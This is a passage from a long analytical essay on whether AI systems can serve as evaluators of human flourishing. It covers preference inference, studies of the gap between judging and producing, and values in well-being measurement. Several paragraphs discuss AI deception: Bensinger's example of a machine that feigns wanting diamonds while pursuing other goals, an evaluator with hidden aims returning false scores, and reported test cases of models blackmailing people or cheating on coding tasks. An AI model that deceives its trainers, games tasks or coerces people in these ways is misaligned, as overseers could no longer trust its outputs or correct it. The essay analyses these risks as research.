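The formula assumes that people's disagreements are random variation around a single set of scores. A split of 73 to 27 gives the clinic the same lead whether the islanders were all nearly indifferent or the 27 would have to emigrate without the factory.

### The argument from patterns

Philosophers had already asked what someone must pick up to learn an evaluative word from examples. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith start from how descriptive information changes moral judgments. Someone hears that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. They decide it was right when they learn that it was necessary to save a life, then judge it wrong again when they learn that many more people died as a result.

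Children meet only a limited number of actions that adults call right or wrong, then judge new ones, mostly in ways that other speakers can follow. If the right actions had nothing in common that a child could pick up, the examples would not help the child judge the next case. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that the descriptive facts must contain a pattern, even if it is very complicated. They direct the argument at particularists, who doubt that morality depends on general principles. If sound, it also undermines the claim that flourishing is shapeless, meaning that flourishing lives share no pattern that anyone could state in neutral terms.

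A defender of shapelessness can accept that there is a pattern but say that only people with the right sensibility can see it. Tactful actions resemble one another in being tactful, and a child learns to notice this by coming to care about other people's feelings. Similarly, someone with a sense of humour can recognise a new joke as funny without knowing any neutral feature that all funny jokes share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces particularism back to Aristotle, who thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part" and that in particular cases "judgment depends on perception".

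Jackson, Pettit and Smith could ask what this sensibility responds to. A child receives only light and sound from outside, and her brain turns them into the judgment that her aunt was tactful. If it does this reliably, the actions she judges tactful share at least one pattern, which is that they lead a brain like hers to that judgment. The defender can accept this too, but answer that someone who didn't know what the child cares about would have no reason to group those actions together, so the pattern wouldn't help an outsider understand tact.

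### What a trained network shows

A neural network receives numbers that stand for words or pixels and performs arithmetic on them. If its outputs match people's judgments on new cases, then a finite procedure with neutral inputs can reproduce those judgments, at least for cases like those tested. That is evidence against the strongest form of shapelessness, the claim that no such procedure exists.

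But people may not be able to use the procedure as a principle. Roberts discusses whether "a manageable and useful set of finite principles" could sum up how context affects an evaluation. A network's billions of weights are finite, but nobody could learn to be tactful by reading them. Particularists who deny only that there are useful general principles can therefore accept that the network works.

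The network might not have learned a general rule. Researchers in statistical learning theory distinguish induction from transduction. In induction, a learner derives a rule from examples and applies it to new cases. In transduction, the learner uses the examples to reach conclusions about particular new cases without first deriving a rule, which is sometimes more accurate. A person might similarly recognise that a remark was cruel by comparing it with remembered remarks, without relying on a principle about cruelty, though it is hard to find out whether people do this.

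A language model is also unlike McDowell's outsider, who tries to predict where people will apply "tactful" without understanding why they admire tact. The model's training text includes novels, advice columns and quarrels in which people explain why a remark was tactless. McDowell could say that the model succeeds because it has learned from these explanations. A better test would be to train a network on recordings of the islanders' dinners, with all evaluative words removed, and tell it only which actions counted as tactful. If it could then identify tactful actions at new dinners as well as the islanders do, McDowell's position would be much harder to defend.

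Any finite set of examples also fits more than one pattern. Suppose every flourishing island in the training data had both close friendships and high satisfaction scores. One network might learn to detect friendship and another high scores, and they would give the same results until they were tested on a lonely island where people had learned to give the expected answers on surveys. The argument from patterns shows that a successful learner has found some pattern, but it may not be the one its teachers had in mind.

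### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that a language model could already do much of the evaluator's work. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, and Barnett observed that it usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions and did what people meant rather than what they literally said. He concluded that it could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, at least when given text descriptions of them.

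Barnett distinguished this from the claim that GPT-4 understood human values, since an AI might understand them perfectly and still lie about them or refuse to answer. His point was that people could ask GPT-4 about an outcome and get a usable judgment. He expected later models that also handled images to be good enough to serve as a "human value function", which a programmer could in principle connect to a general-purpose maximiser. That arrangement is very close to the recipe. He did not say that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that connecting a model to a maximiser in this way would be safe.

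Barnett thought this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. They had long treated specifying what people value as a difficult problem, separate from making a machine pursue it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, calling it a "pretty realistic" fictional depiction of AI. Barnett also pointed out that Yudkowsky's essay on wishes describes the task as capturing the judgments "you would make", which seems to require only an ordinary person's judgment.

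Yudkowsky replied, much as he later did in an addition to the essay, that the complexity of human values mattered because a machine was very unlikely to acquire such complicated preferences by accident, not because it would fail to understand them. He thought that teaching a machine to predict those values helps make it prefer them only as much as smooth ball bearings help in building a perpetual motion machine.

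One participant suggested that the complicated preferences might now fit into a very short instruction: ask GPT what is good. Another replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. This comparison slightly understates the model's advantages, because a stranger would know almost nothing about the decision and couldn't answer thousands of questions a second, while a language model inside the machine could read every plan in full.

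Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued that preferences should be harder to get right than beliefs because reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs. A machine that is wrong about chemistry will do badly at other tasks that depend on chemistry, but one that places no value on human welfare can be just as good at chemistry as one that does. A critic answered that training can penalise bad choices as well as false beliefs, so developers can provide the same kind of correction wherever they like. Bensinger replied with the example of a machine trained to make as many diamonds as possible. It might want to calculate digits of pi and have worked out that making diamonds for now is the best way to get the chance. Training would reward this machine just as much as one that wanted diamonds.

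Bensinger's objection is about motive, so it matters less for the recipe than for a machine whose preferences form during training. But an evaluator with hidden aims could still return false scores to achieve them.

Soares raised a problem that applies even to a completely honest evaluator. He thought the difficulty was to find a concept that was "robustly worth optimizing for", meaning that the result would still be good if a powerful machine pursued it to extremes. He didn't think it mattered that GPT-4 gave good answers to ethical dilemmas, such as what to do if a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. People can answer everyday dilemmas sensibly without having such a concept. Barnett asked him to name something in this area that people could do and language models still couldn't do by 2028. Soares replied that even people couldn't directly state what was worth optimising for,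 though sufficiently careful people might point to it indirectly, for example by telling a machine to work out what they would want after long reflection.

Soares also conceded that he didn't think learning human values was especially hard if indirect methods are allowed. He estimated that choosing something worth optimising for was less than a fifth of the whole difficulty. He thought it was much harder to make a machine pursue any chosen target at all.

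### Two meanings of "human values"

The researcher Steven Byrnes thought the two sides were talking past each other because they meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in various situations. Yudkowsky and Soares meant something closer to what people would endorse after much reflection. One version of this is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

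Anyone can find out what people say they value by asking GPT-4 or, as Byrnes remarked, a random person. Finding out what they would value on reflection might require moral concepts and arguments that nobody has thought of yet. Byrnes considered this about as hard as making original scientific discoveries, and far beyond GPT-4. He also said he wasn't sure the idea was coherent.

The two meanings lead to different evaluators. An evaluator that learned from the obedience-loving islanders' answers would favor obedience too. To track their reflective values instead, it would have to predict whether they would still admire obedience after living elsewhere, reading history and arguing with their daughters. It would also need a rule for which kinds of reflection count, since a year in a monastery and a year in law school might change a person's values in different ways.

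Barnett accepted the distinction but thought GPT-4 was still a substantial advance. Yudkowsky himself had recommended starting with machines that carry out limited tasks. Curing cancer without killing patients or causing other damage requires some grasp of what people value, but much less than designing the best possible future does. An ordinary person's judgment might be enough for such tasks.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

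By the end of 2026, the dispute had moved away from whether machines could understand what people value. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recalls that Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating this in 2019. AlphaGo Zero, one of the best-known systems of that period, had learned Go from millions of games against itself, and it was unclear how anyone would teach human values to a system like that. Training on huge amounts of human writing changed that. The post *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) goes further and claims that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer, which they couldn't do ten years earlier.

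Barnett has since moved from arguing about judgment to arguing about motive. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's friendly statements are weak evidence of what is going on inside it, because developers kept training it until it made them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that many different goals could lead a machine to act nicely for a while. Barnett and colleagues reply that this reasoning would also make us suspect a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies, since a poisoner might do the same. They think the ordinary explanation is better when there is no specific evidence of a plot.

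The cookie example works because we already know a lot about co-workers, including that very few of them would poison anyone. The dispute is partly about whether we know anything comparable about AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares cited cases of models blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks or encouraging users' delusions as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues replied that these are all recognisably human kinds of bad behaviour, and that they are rare.

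Soares hadn't changed his mind either. In 2025, the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him why helpful chatbots shouldn't give people hope. He answered with the book's analogy to human evolution: humans ended up wanting things, such as ice cream, that nobody could have predicted from the process that shaped them. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could shape brains only indirectly, through genes, while training adjusts every weight in a network.

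Barnett's 2023 claim is therefore fairly well supported, as long as it is about what people would ordinarily say. An evaluator like GPT-4 could have recognised that the Outcome Pump's result, a mother's dead body far from the fire, was not what her son wanted. It is much less clear that such an evaluator would recognise what people would value on reflection, or that its judgments would remain reliable under a powerful search.

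### Separating preferences from mistakes

Comparisons and text are both records of human behaviour, and people make mistakes. An evaluator that learns from them has to decide which actions reflect people's preferences and which are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to decide this.

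They describe a person as having a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and blunders. The resulting behaviour is a policy π, a rule for what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward R, which is like trying to recover two numbers from their product. Suppose an islander regularly plays draughts against the governor and always loses. He may want to win but play badly. He may want to flatter the governor and be skilled at losing on purpose. Or he may want nothing in particular and move his pieces out of habit. Each explanation can fit every move he will ever make. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what he would do in every situation, so watching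 him for longer wouldn't help.

The first theorem is easy to prove. For any reward function, we can define a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour. The pair fits perfectly, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function. This could have serious consequences if a machine acted on its guess about the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

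Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, doesn't help us choose among explanations of a person's behaviour. They measure how simple an explanation is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest description. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than that. One is that the person has no preferences and just behaves that way. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment and always succeeds. A third is that they want to avoid exactly what they do and always fail.

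A sensible explanation probably takes longer to describe, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's preferences would have to include such details. It would also depend on who gave it, because Americans and Indians in another study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case but don't claim to prove it.

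There is a more rigorous proof that simplicity does not distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite. Putting a minus sign before both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the two cancel out, and makes the description only slightly longer. The islander who plays badly while wanting to win can then be described as playing well while wanting to lose. The result does depend on using a reasonable programming language, because somebody could invent one in which the true explanation is the shortest, but they would have to know the true explanation first.

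Two accounts of the islander may predict the same moves, but a machine designed to help him would teach him to play better if one account were true and leave him alone if the other were. An evaluator's designer therefore can't treat the accounts as interchangeable. An ambiguity like this would be harmless to physicists, who, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, can use either of two theories that make all the same predictions.

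### Assumptions that get round the result

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well. Observation alone can't supply these. They compare this to Hume's point about "is" and "ought".

Several assumptions could link people's choices to their preferences. An economist can assume that people choose what they prefer, which would imply that the islander likes losing. Another option is to assume that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. Researchers usually model this by having the probability of an action rise exponentially with its value. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a reward model that learns from comparisons already relies on such an assumption.

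Random mistakes average out over many answers, but systematic ones do not. Suppose 73 out of 100 islanders would prefer the clinic if they thought about it, but the questionnaire always lists the factory first, and 40 per cent of those 73 just tick the first box. Then only about 44 choose the clinic, so the reward model scores the factory higher. Asking ten thousand islanders would only make the model more confident in that ranking. The designer could alternate the order of the options, but that assumes the order shouldn't matter.

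Other researchers have built specific biases into their models, such as a tendency to plan only a few steps ahead or to overvalue immediate rewards. This lets them estimate a person's preferences and the strength of those biases together. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention a method that starts by assuming mistakes are random, then adapts its model of the planner to fit systematic ones. They hope to infer the rest from a few modest assumptions and enough data.

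People make these judgments about one another every day, and often agree. Almost anyone who watched the draughts games would conclude that the islander wanted to win, especially if he swore each time he lost a piece. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others want and how they make mistakes. A language model may learn to interpret people in the same way from its training text, which would explain why it can usually tell a mistake from a preference.

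That doesn't refute the theorem. The model has learned how people explain behaviour, and a designer who uses its answers as scores is assuming that those explanations are broadly right. That assumption is very safe for the draughts player, but less safe for a woman who has spent 40 years looking after her parents and says she never wanted anything else. Some of her neighbours would take her at her word, and others would say she had learned not to want what she couldn't have. A record of everything she has done and said would be consistent with both explanations, but an evaluator scoring her life must favour one.

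## How well language models judge compared with how well they produce

Christiano and Leike supported the claim that judging is easier than producing mainly with everyday examples and general points about computation. Researchers can test the claim by having a language model both produce answers and judge them. Their results support it fairly well where a fixed procedure or a known fact settles whether an answer is right. The evidence is weaker where there is no answer key, as is the case for flourishing.

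### Checking a route without being able to find one

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but no known method quickly finds one in every network. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of proposed routes, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new networks, the model gave the correct route the higher score 99.3 per cent of the time. But when the researchers had it write routes itself, it never produced a correct one, even for the networks in its training data.

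This is surprising because the score came from the model's own probability of writing the route:

r = β ln(π / π₀)

Here π is the probability that the trained model writes the route, π₀ is the same probability before training, and β is a fixed positive number. The score measures how much training has raised the probability, but the probability itself may still be tiny. Razin and colleagues proved that a model can score every correct route above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if training has multiplied its chance of writing a correct route by no more than e^(δ/β). Suppose that chance was one in a billion before training and δ/β is 2. The factor is then about 7.4, so a model that judges perfectly might still have only about one chance in 135 million of writing a correct route.

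A premise of the capability argument was that judging flourishing takes the same abilities as pursuing it. This experiment shows that a single network can have one kind of ability and completely lack the other. But the researchers had an exact rule for labelling the training routes as right or wrong, and nobody has such a rule for islands.

They also found that reward models of this type depend heavily on exact wording and often did worse than a more common design when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. Such an evaluator might change its score for the clinic because somebody had reworded the plan.

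### Recognising facts before recalling them

People can often recognise a name that they couldn't recall. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes this factual gap from the computational gap between checking and finding a solution to puzzles like the Hamiltonian cycle, and from the aesthetic gap between appreciating Shakespeare and writing like him. To study the factual gap, the researchers trained eight models on invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to confirm the facts before they could state them. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to state the old ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

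The same gap appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 when the researchers asked about basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right final score half the time, but it accepted 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of wrong ones. Longer reasoning did not close the gap.

The models also made recognition errors when facts changed. After Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models stated the new answer but often still confirmed the old one. The study did not test values, but an evaluator might have the same problem. If the islanders stopped admiring obedience, a model trained on their writing from before and after the change might approve of both an obedient island and a free one.

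### Exam questions with and without an answer key

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports much less difference between judging and producing. In one test, models answered mathematics problems and exam questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, without seeing any options. In another, they saw each option separately and said whether it was correct. They got credit for a question only if they accepted the right option and rejected all the others. Scores on the two tests were close, and smaller models were worse at checking.

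The strict marking explains part of this. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so a model may need to make ten correct decisions to earn credit. If it made each decision correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get credit for only about 60 per cent of ten-option questions. Checking a single proposal could therefore still be much easier than answering. But an evaluator that compares thousands of plans also has to avoid many errors, because giving one terrible plan a very high score is enough to make it choose badly.

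Models did much better when they saw all the options together, but they may not have needed to understand the questions. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the options alone, and it picked the right one 41 per cent of the time on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give 10 per cent. In one biology question, the right answer was much longer than the others. A reward model trained on pairs of futures could learn similar shortcuts, such as preferring the more detailed description.

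Models marked solutions much more accurately when they had an answer key. When the researchers had DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion weights, mark solutions to hard mathematics problems, its agreement with the true marks was 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With the correct answers, its agreement rose to 0.98. A model with only 1.7 billion weights reached 0.97 with the answers, far better than the model about 400 times its size managed without them. On two other sets of exam questions, more than 80 per cent of the mistakes that leading models made without a key were wrong answers accepted as correct.

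An evaluator of flourishing would have to work without an answer key. To write one, someone would first have to decide how well people live in each future, which is the evaluator's job.

### Judging answers to unsolved questions

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and wanted models to help judge answers to them. To measure how well models judged, they first used very hard exam questions with known answers, which they hid from the models. As models became more capable, their accuracy in judging rose faster than their accuracy in answering. OpenAI's o3, for example, answered 20 per cent of the questions correctly but judged answers with 65 per cent accuracy.

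These percentages exaggerate the difference. Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no judgments right, but almost never produces the answer to a hard question. A judge could also score well by rejecting every answer. The published figures imply that only 65 of the 500 answers in the researchers' main comparison of judging methods were right, so rejecting them all would have been 87 per cent accurate.

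The method whose approvals were most often right combined repeated checks by two models. It was 85.4 per cent accurate, slightly less than if it had rejected every answer. It approved 40 answers, of which 16 were right, and missed the other 49 right answers. Its approvals would still save a human expert a lot of work, because 40 per cent of them were right, compared with 13 per cent of the whole set of answers. But an agent that acted on every approval would be wrong 60 per cent of the time.

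Models using simple judging methods also overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same company. The models that answered best were not always the best judges. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3, but o3 judged better when neither used the more elaborate checks.

For the unsolved questions, 144 answers passed the automatic checks. People checked 91 of these and found that 10 were correct. Many of the others cited references that didn't exist. Models have improved greatly since 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best ones can do now. But any new result of this kind would need the same comparison with a judge that rejects everything.

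### Choosing between stories

No fact or procedure settles which of two stories is better. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had models write several stories from the same prompt, compare every pair and choose the story that won most often. They treated the judgments of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, as the truth about quality. GPT-5.2 judged the chosen story better than a typical one even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for a model with 8 billion weights than for one with 4 billion.

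The researchers count this as a generation-verification gap, meaning that a model judges better than it produces. Their definition requires only that

V(N) − G > 0

where G is the average quality of a single story and V(N) is the average quality of the story the model picks from N attempts. Any judge whose choices are slightly better than random can pass this test if it has several stories to choose from. The result therefore shows that the models had some useful judgment about stories, but not that judging takes less ability than writing. GPT-5.2 may also simply share their tastes.

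A second experiment relied less on GPT-5.2. The researchers trained the 4-billion-weight model on the verdicts of a frozen copy of itself. The copy compared eight stories at a time, and each story's reward depended on how many of the other seven it beat. The copy used criteria written by people, such as whether the plot was clear, and the researchers added a new criterion every 100 training steps. Three professional annotators then compared 500 pairs of stories each and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time.

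A model's own judgment can improve its writing in ways that people notice, but how large the improvement appears depends on the judge. On one set of writing prompts, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories 69 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 59 per cent. Motwani and colleagues also cite earlier work in which even expert human raters of creative writing agreed only moderately.

Adding the criteria one at a time also helped. With a fixed rubric that included all of them from the start, the reward kept rising almost to its maximum, but quality stalled after a few hundred steps. Training on a single criterion kept raising scores on that criterion, but overall quality peaked at about 100 steps and then fell. A judge that is good enough to choose among a model's ordinary stories may therefore not be good enough to serve as a fixed target for training.

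### Writing down the standard

People wrote the criteria in the story experiment, so it doesn't show whether a model could have written them. In the island example, producing means devising a plan, recognising means telling whether a particular plan would be good, and writing down the standard means saying in advance which plans would count as good. Someone can be good at recognising but bad at writing down the standard, like a shopper who knows the right coat when she sees it but can't describe it to a shop assistant.

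Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested this first with a simple task. They gave models 15 words and a rule, such as "has at least eight letters". The models judged each word separately, listed all the words that fitted, or wrote the rule as a short computer program. The table shows their scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model includes wrong words or leaves out right ones.

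| Size of model (billions of weights) | Judging each word | Listing all the words | Writing the rule as a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| 14 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 72 | 0.77 | 0.48 | not tested |

Writing the program was easy because the models only had to restate a rule they had been given. Listing was much harder, although they had also been given all 15 words. These models had to answer without reasoning first. When two stronger models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, reasoned before answering, the gap between judging and listing almost disappeared, probably because they could apply the rule to one word at a time.

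Models did worse when there was no rule to copy. Chen and colleagues asked them to write tests for computer programs from a short description of what each program should do. Models that were good at judging whether a given program was correct wrote tests that accepted only 19 to 42 per cent of correct programs. The tests caught nearly all the wrong programs, but largely because they rejected so many programs overall. Most faulty tests had the wrong expected result, and some enforced requirements that the description never mentioned. Reasoning first helped Claude Opus 4.8 a great deal but did not help GPT-5.1. Even with reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 was still worse at writing tests than at judging programs.

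A written standard for flourishing could easily go wrong in the same way. A model asked to list the conditions of a good life might include marriage and children, which would exclude a contented monk, even though the model would have recognised him as flourishing from a description of his life. If flourishing is shapeless, no short rule would avoid such mistakes. The recipe can work without a written standard, but people might want one to inspect the evaluator before trusting it.

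Asking another model to review a written standard also helps less than one might expect. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues took lists of synonyms and either added wrong words or removed right ones. Two mid-sized models caught 71 and 86 per cent of the wrong words but restored only 10 and 15 per cent of the missing ones. The largest model restored 38 per cent, but it also added an average of more than five unsupported words to lists that were already complete. Some of those additions may have been correct, because the dictionary behind the lists omits some real synonyms. But GPT-5.1 also had trouble with omissions when the lists followed simple letter rules, which leave no doubt about which words belong.

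A reviewer can challenge any word on a list, but has to think of a missing word before noticing that it is missing. The same is true of a definition of a good life.

Known good cases can help identify faulty criteria. When Chen and colleagues discarded every set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct, the remaining sets wrongly rejected at most about 5 per cent of other correct programs, compared with 58 to 92 per cent before. Only 5 to 39 per cent of the sets survived, depending on the model. Designers could similarly discard any definition of flourishing that condemned a life almost everyone agreed was going well. This would protect the monk only if the examples included a monk.

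### Open-ended work at the end of 2026

Much of this evidence comes from small models or models released in 2025. More recent results come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

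Models still did poorly on some tasks that called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two that METR gave them. Models fell short of human performance at scoring philosophical arguments, and when they designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

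Scoring a philosophical argument has no set procedure, so it is closer to judging flourishing than checking a route through a network is. Designing a test is more like writing down a standard. But METR compared models with people, which doesn't test the reply that judging is easier than producing. A model could be worse than a philosopher at scoring arguments and still be better at scoring them than at writing them.

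Motwani and colleagues write that the gap between models' performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones has widened. One likely cause is that developers can train models by trial and error on code and mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt. Newsroom America notes that this kind of training is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

If models could judge open-ended work reliably, developers could use those judgments in place of the automatic checks, and the difference should shrink. Motwani and colleagues did this for short stories, with a small model and criteria that people had written. But the difference has grown, which suggests that models' judgment of most open-ended work is not yet reliable enough to train on, even if they judge such work better than they produce it.

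## Whose values a measure or a trained evaluator carries

Somebody has to give an evaluator a standard, however well it judges open-ended work. One proposal for keeping the evaluator neutral is to settle the contested questions once, write the answers into a standard and let the evaluator apply it. For example, the islanders could vote on what flourishing means, and everything after the vote would be measurement. This fails if applying the standard raises the contested questions again each time. Philosophers of science have argued about a similar problem, because researchers who study well-being also have to decide what to measure.

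### Mixed claims

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claim" for an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. The judgment may be moral, prudential (about what is good for the person concerned), political or aesthetic. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim. Researchers can check whether people with longer commutes score lower, but first they have to decide what to score. Some psychologists measure the balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, some ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, and some look for signs of good functioning, such as competence and a sense of meaning. A scientist who uses her field's standard questionnaire also adopts a view of what well-being is, even if she has never thought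 about it.

How researchers define well-being limits what they can find. Researchers who use life satisfaction questionnaires can't identify someone who is doing well but complains all the time, and those who measure only emotions can't identify a tortured artist who is doing well, even if the artist eagerly endorses that life.

Values enter science in other ways too. A researcher may study commuting because she cares about commuters, or demand stronger evidence because a mistake would be harmful. Alexandrova points out that a claim about well-being would still be mixed without these influences, because its meaning includes a view about what makes a life go well.

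Holroyd, following Nagel, proposes putting the definition in an if-clause, but someone still has to choose the definition. Alexandrova considers three ways to choose it. Scientists could adopt the community's definition, but its members disagree. They could test every definition, but there are too many, including well-being as knowledge of God or as a meditative state. Or they could leave the choice to philosophers or voters and then study the facts, which amounts to settling the standard once.

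She objects to this last option because value choices "keep reoccurring throughout" the research. If well-being means authentic happiness, somebody has to decide which happiness is authentic. Economists who define it as getting what one prefers have to separate "clean" preferences from those that shouldn't count. A researcher who sees divorce only as a loss will measure shock and loneliness soon afterwards, while one who thinks it can also change people for the better will follow divorced people for years. Scientists also learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists believe that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they know how institutions harm orphans.

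Holroyd considers a related objection to the if-clause. A study of how religiosity affects the number of friends people have must define "religiosity" and "friend", then define the contested words in those definitions, and so on. He thinks scientists can accept this, because the benefits come from stating the main finding clearly. That is reasonable for a journal article, which can leave "friend" a little vague. But an evaluator scoring the island has to decide, at least implicitly, whether the man who loses to the governor at draughts every week is the governor's friend.

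### Choosing a measure in the open

Alexandrova doesn't want to ban mixed claims, but she warns of two dangers. The first, imposition, happens when scientists study people using a view of well-being that those people have good reason to reject. For example, eminent economists have proposed measuring national well-being by the average balance of positive and negative emotions, and citizens might object that trust, kindness and justice matter too. The second, inattention, happens when researchers don't notice that they are making a value judgment. A British Treasury economist, for example, once told a civil servant that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

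Her solution is procedural objectivity, meaning that people can trust the values behind a measure because of how the researchers chose them. She proposes three rules:

1. State the value judgments behind the measure, and acknowledge the alternatives.
2. Check whether the result holds under all the main views of well-being.
3. If it doesn't, choose the measure through public deliberation that includes the people it will affect.

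The second rule can make the third unnecessary. Conditions that help children grow up healthier, happier and closer to other people are good for them on most theories. However, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found in a 2010 article that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. So whether economic growth makes people better off may depend on which of the two is measured.

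Alexandrova's example of deliberation is a consultation that Britain's Office for National Statistics held between 2010 and 2012. The Office published possible measures of national well-being and asked the public whether anything was missing. The final measure included happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning, along with life expectancy and educational achievement. The statisticians settled disputes between experts by including as many items as was practical.

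Consultation makes a measure less likely to leave out something that somebody cares about. But an agent choosing between a factory and a clinic also needs to know how much each item in the measure counts, and that is harder to settle when there are more items. If value choices recur throughout research, one consultation won't be enough. Alexandrova admits that consultations are expensive and may not work, but she thinks it would be wrong not to try.

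### Values in an envelope

Christiano imagined telling a machine to want whatever was written in a certain envelope. In *Managing Values in Science*, the philosopher of science Eric Winsberg (2024) doubts that anyone could write down the values it would have to contain. He thinks most proposals for handling values in science assume that people can "package" values for transfer, so that the public can give scientists a list to apply or scientists can give the public a list of the values they used.

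Suppose you want to cross a road as a truck approaches, and you ask a friend who is an expert on trucks whether you have time. To answer, she has to estimate when the truck will arrive and weigh your being hit against your getting across. Telling her to err on the side of safety doesn't help unless you say by how much. When the chance of being hit is 1 in 10,000, you should cross if being hit is 1,000 times as bad as getting across is good, but wait if it is 100,000 times as bad, even though both ratios put safety first. Similarly, knowing that the public values the environment doesn't help scientists much unless they also know what people would give up to protect it.

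Winsberg uses "values" to mean the utilities of decision theory, the numbers that U supplies in the recipe. The relevant outcomes include distant consequences. If an inspector wrongly passes a faulty belt buckle, a buyer's trousers may fall down in class, or a buyer may fall off a mountain. A complete envelope would need a number for every such outcome. Winsberg also argues for what he calls the entanglement thesis, that people often can't tell how much of a decision came from their preferences and how much from their beliefs about what would happen.

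His main example is a computer model of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa. The modellers divided drinkers into fifths by wealth. Dividing them into tenths would have shown whether the policy moved money from the poorest tenth to the next poorest. Somebody who thinks impoverishing the poorest tenth is terrible will want that detail. Somebody who cares most about the roughly 20,000 deaths the model predicts the policy would prevent over 20 years might prefer fifths, because the extra detail could distract from the benefits. The choice also depends on how much each person cares about a transfer of wealth in 30 years compared with one today. The right choice therefore depends partly on values, but a public consultation is unlikely to cover it.

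The example also casts doubt on the separation of the predictor from the evaluator. If the predictor describes the islanders only in fifths, the evaluator may have no information about the poorest tenth. A machine still has some advantages, because the recipe keeps probabilities and scores apart by design and the evaluator can query the predictor about every islander. Predictions and values are harder to separate in the human answers that train the evaluator. An islander may say she prefers the clinic only because she overestimates how many people it will cure. A designer could reduce this problem by describing the results in full before asking her to choose.

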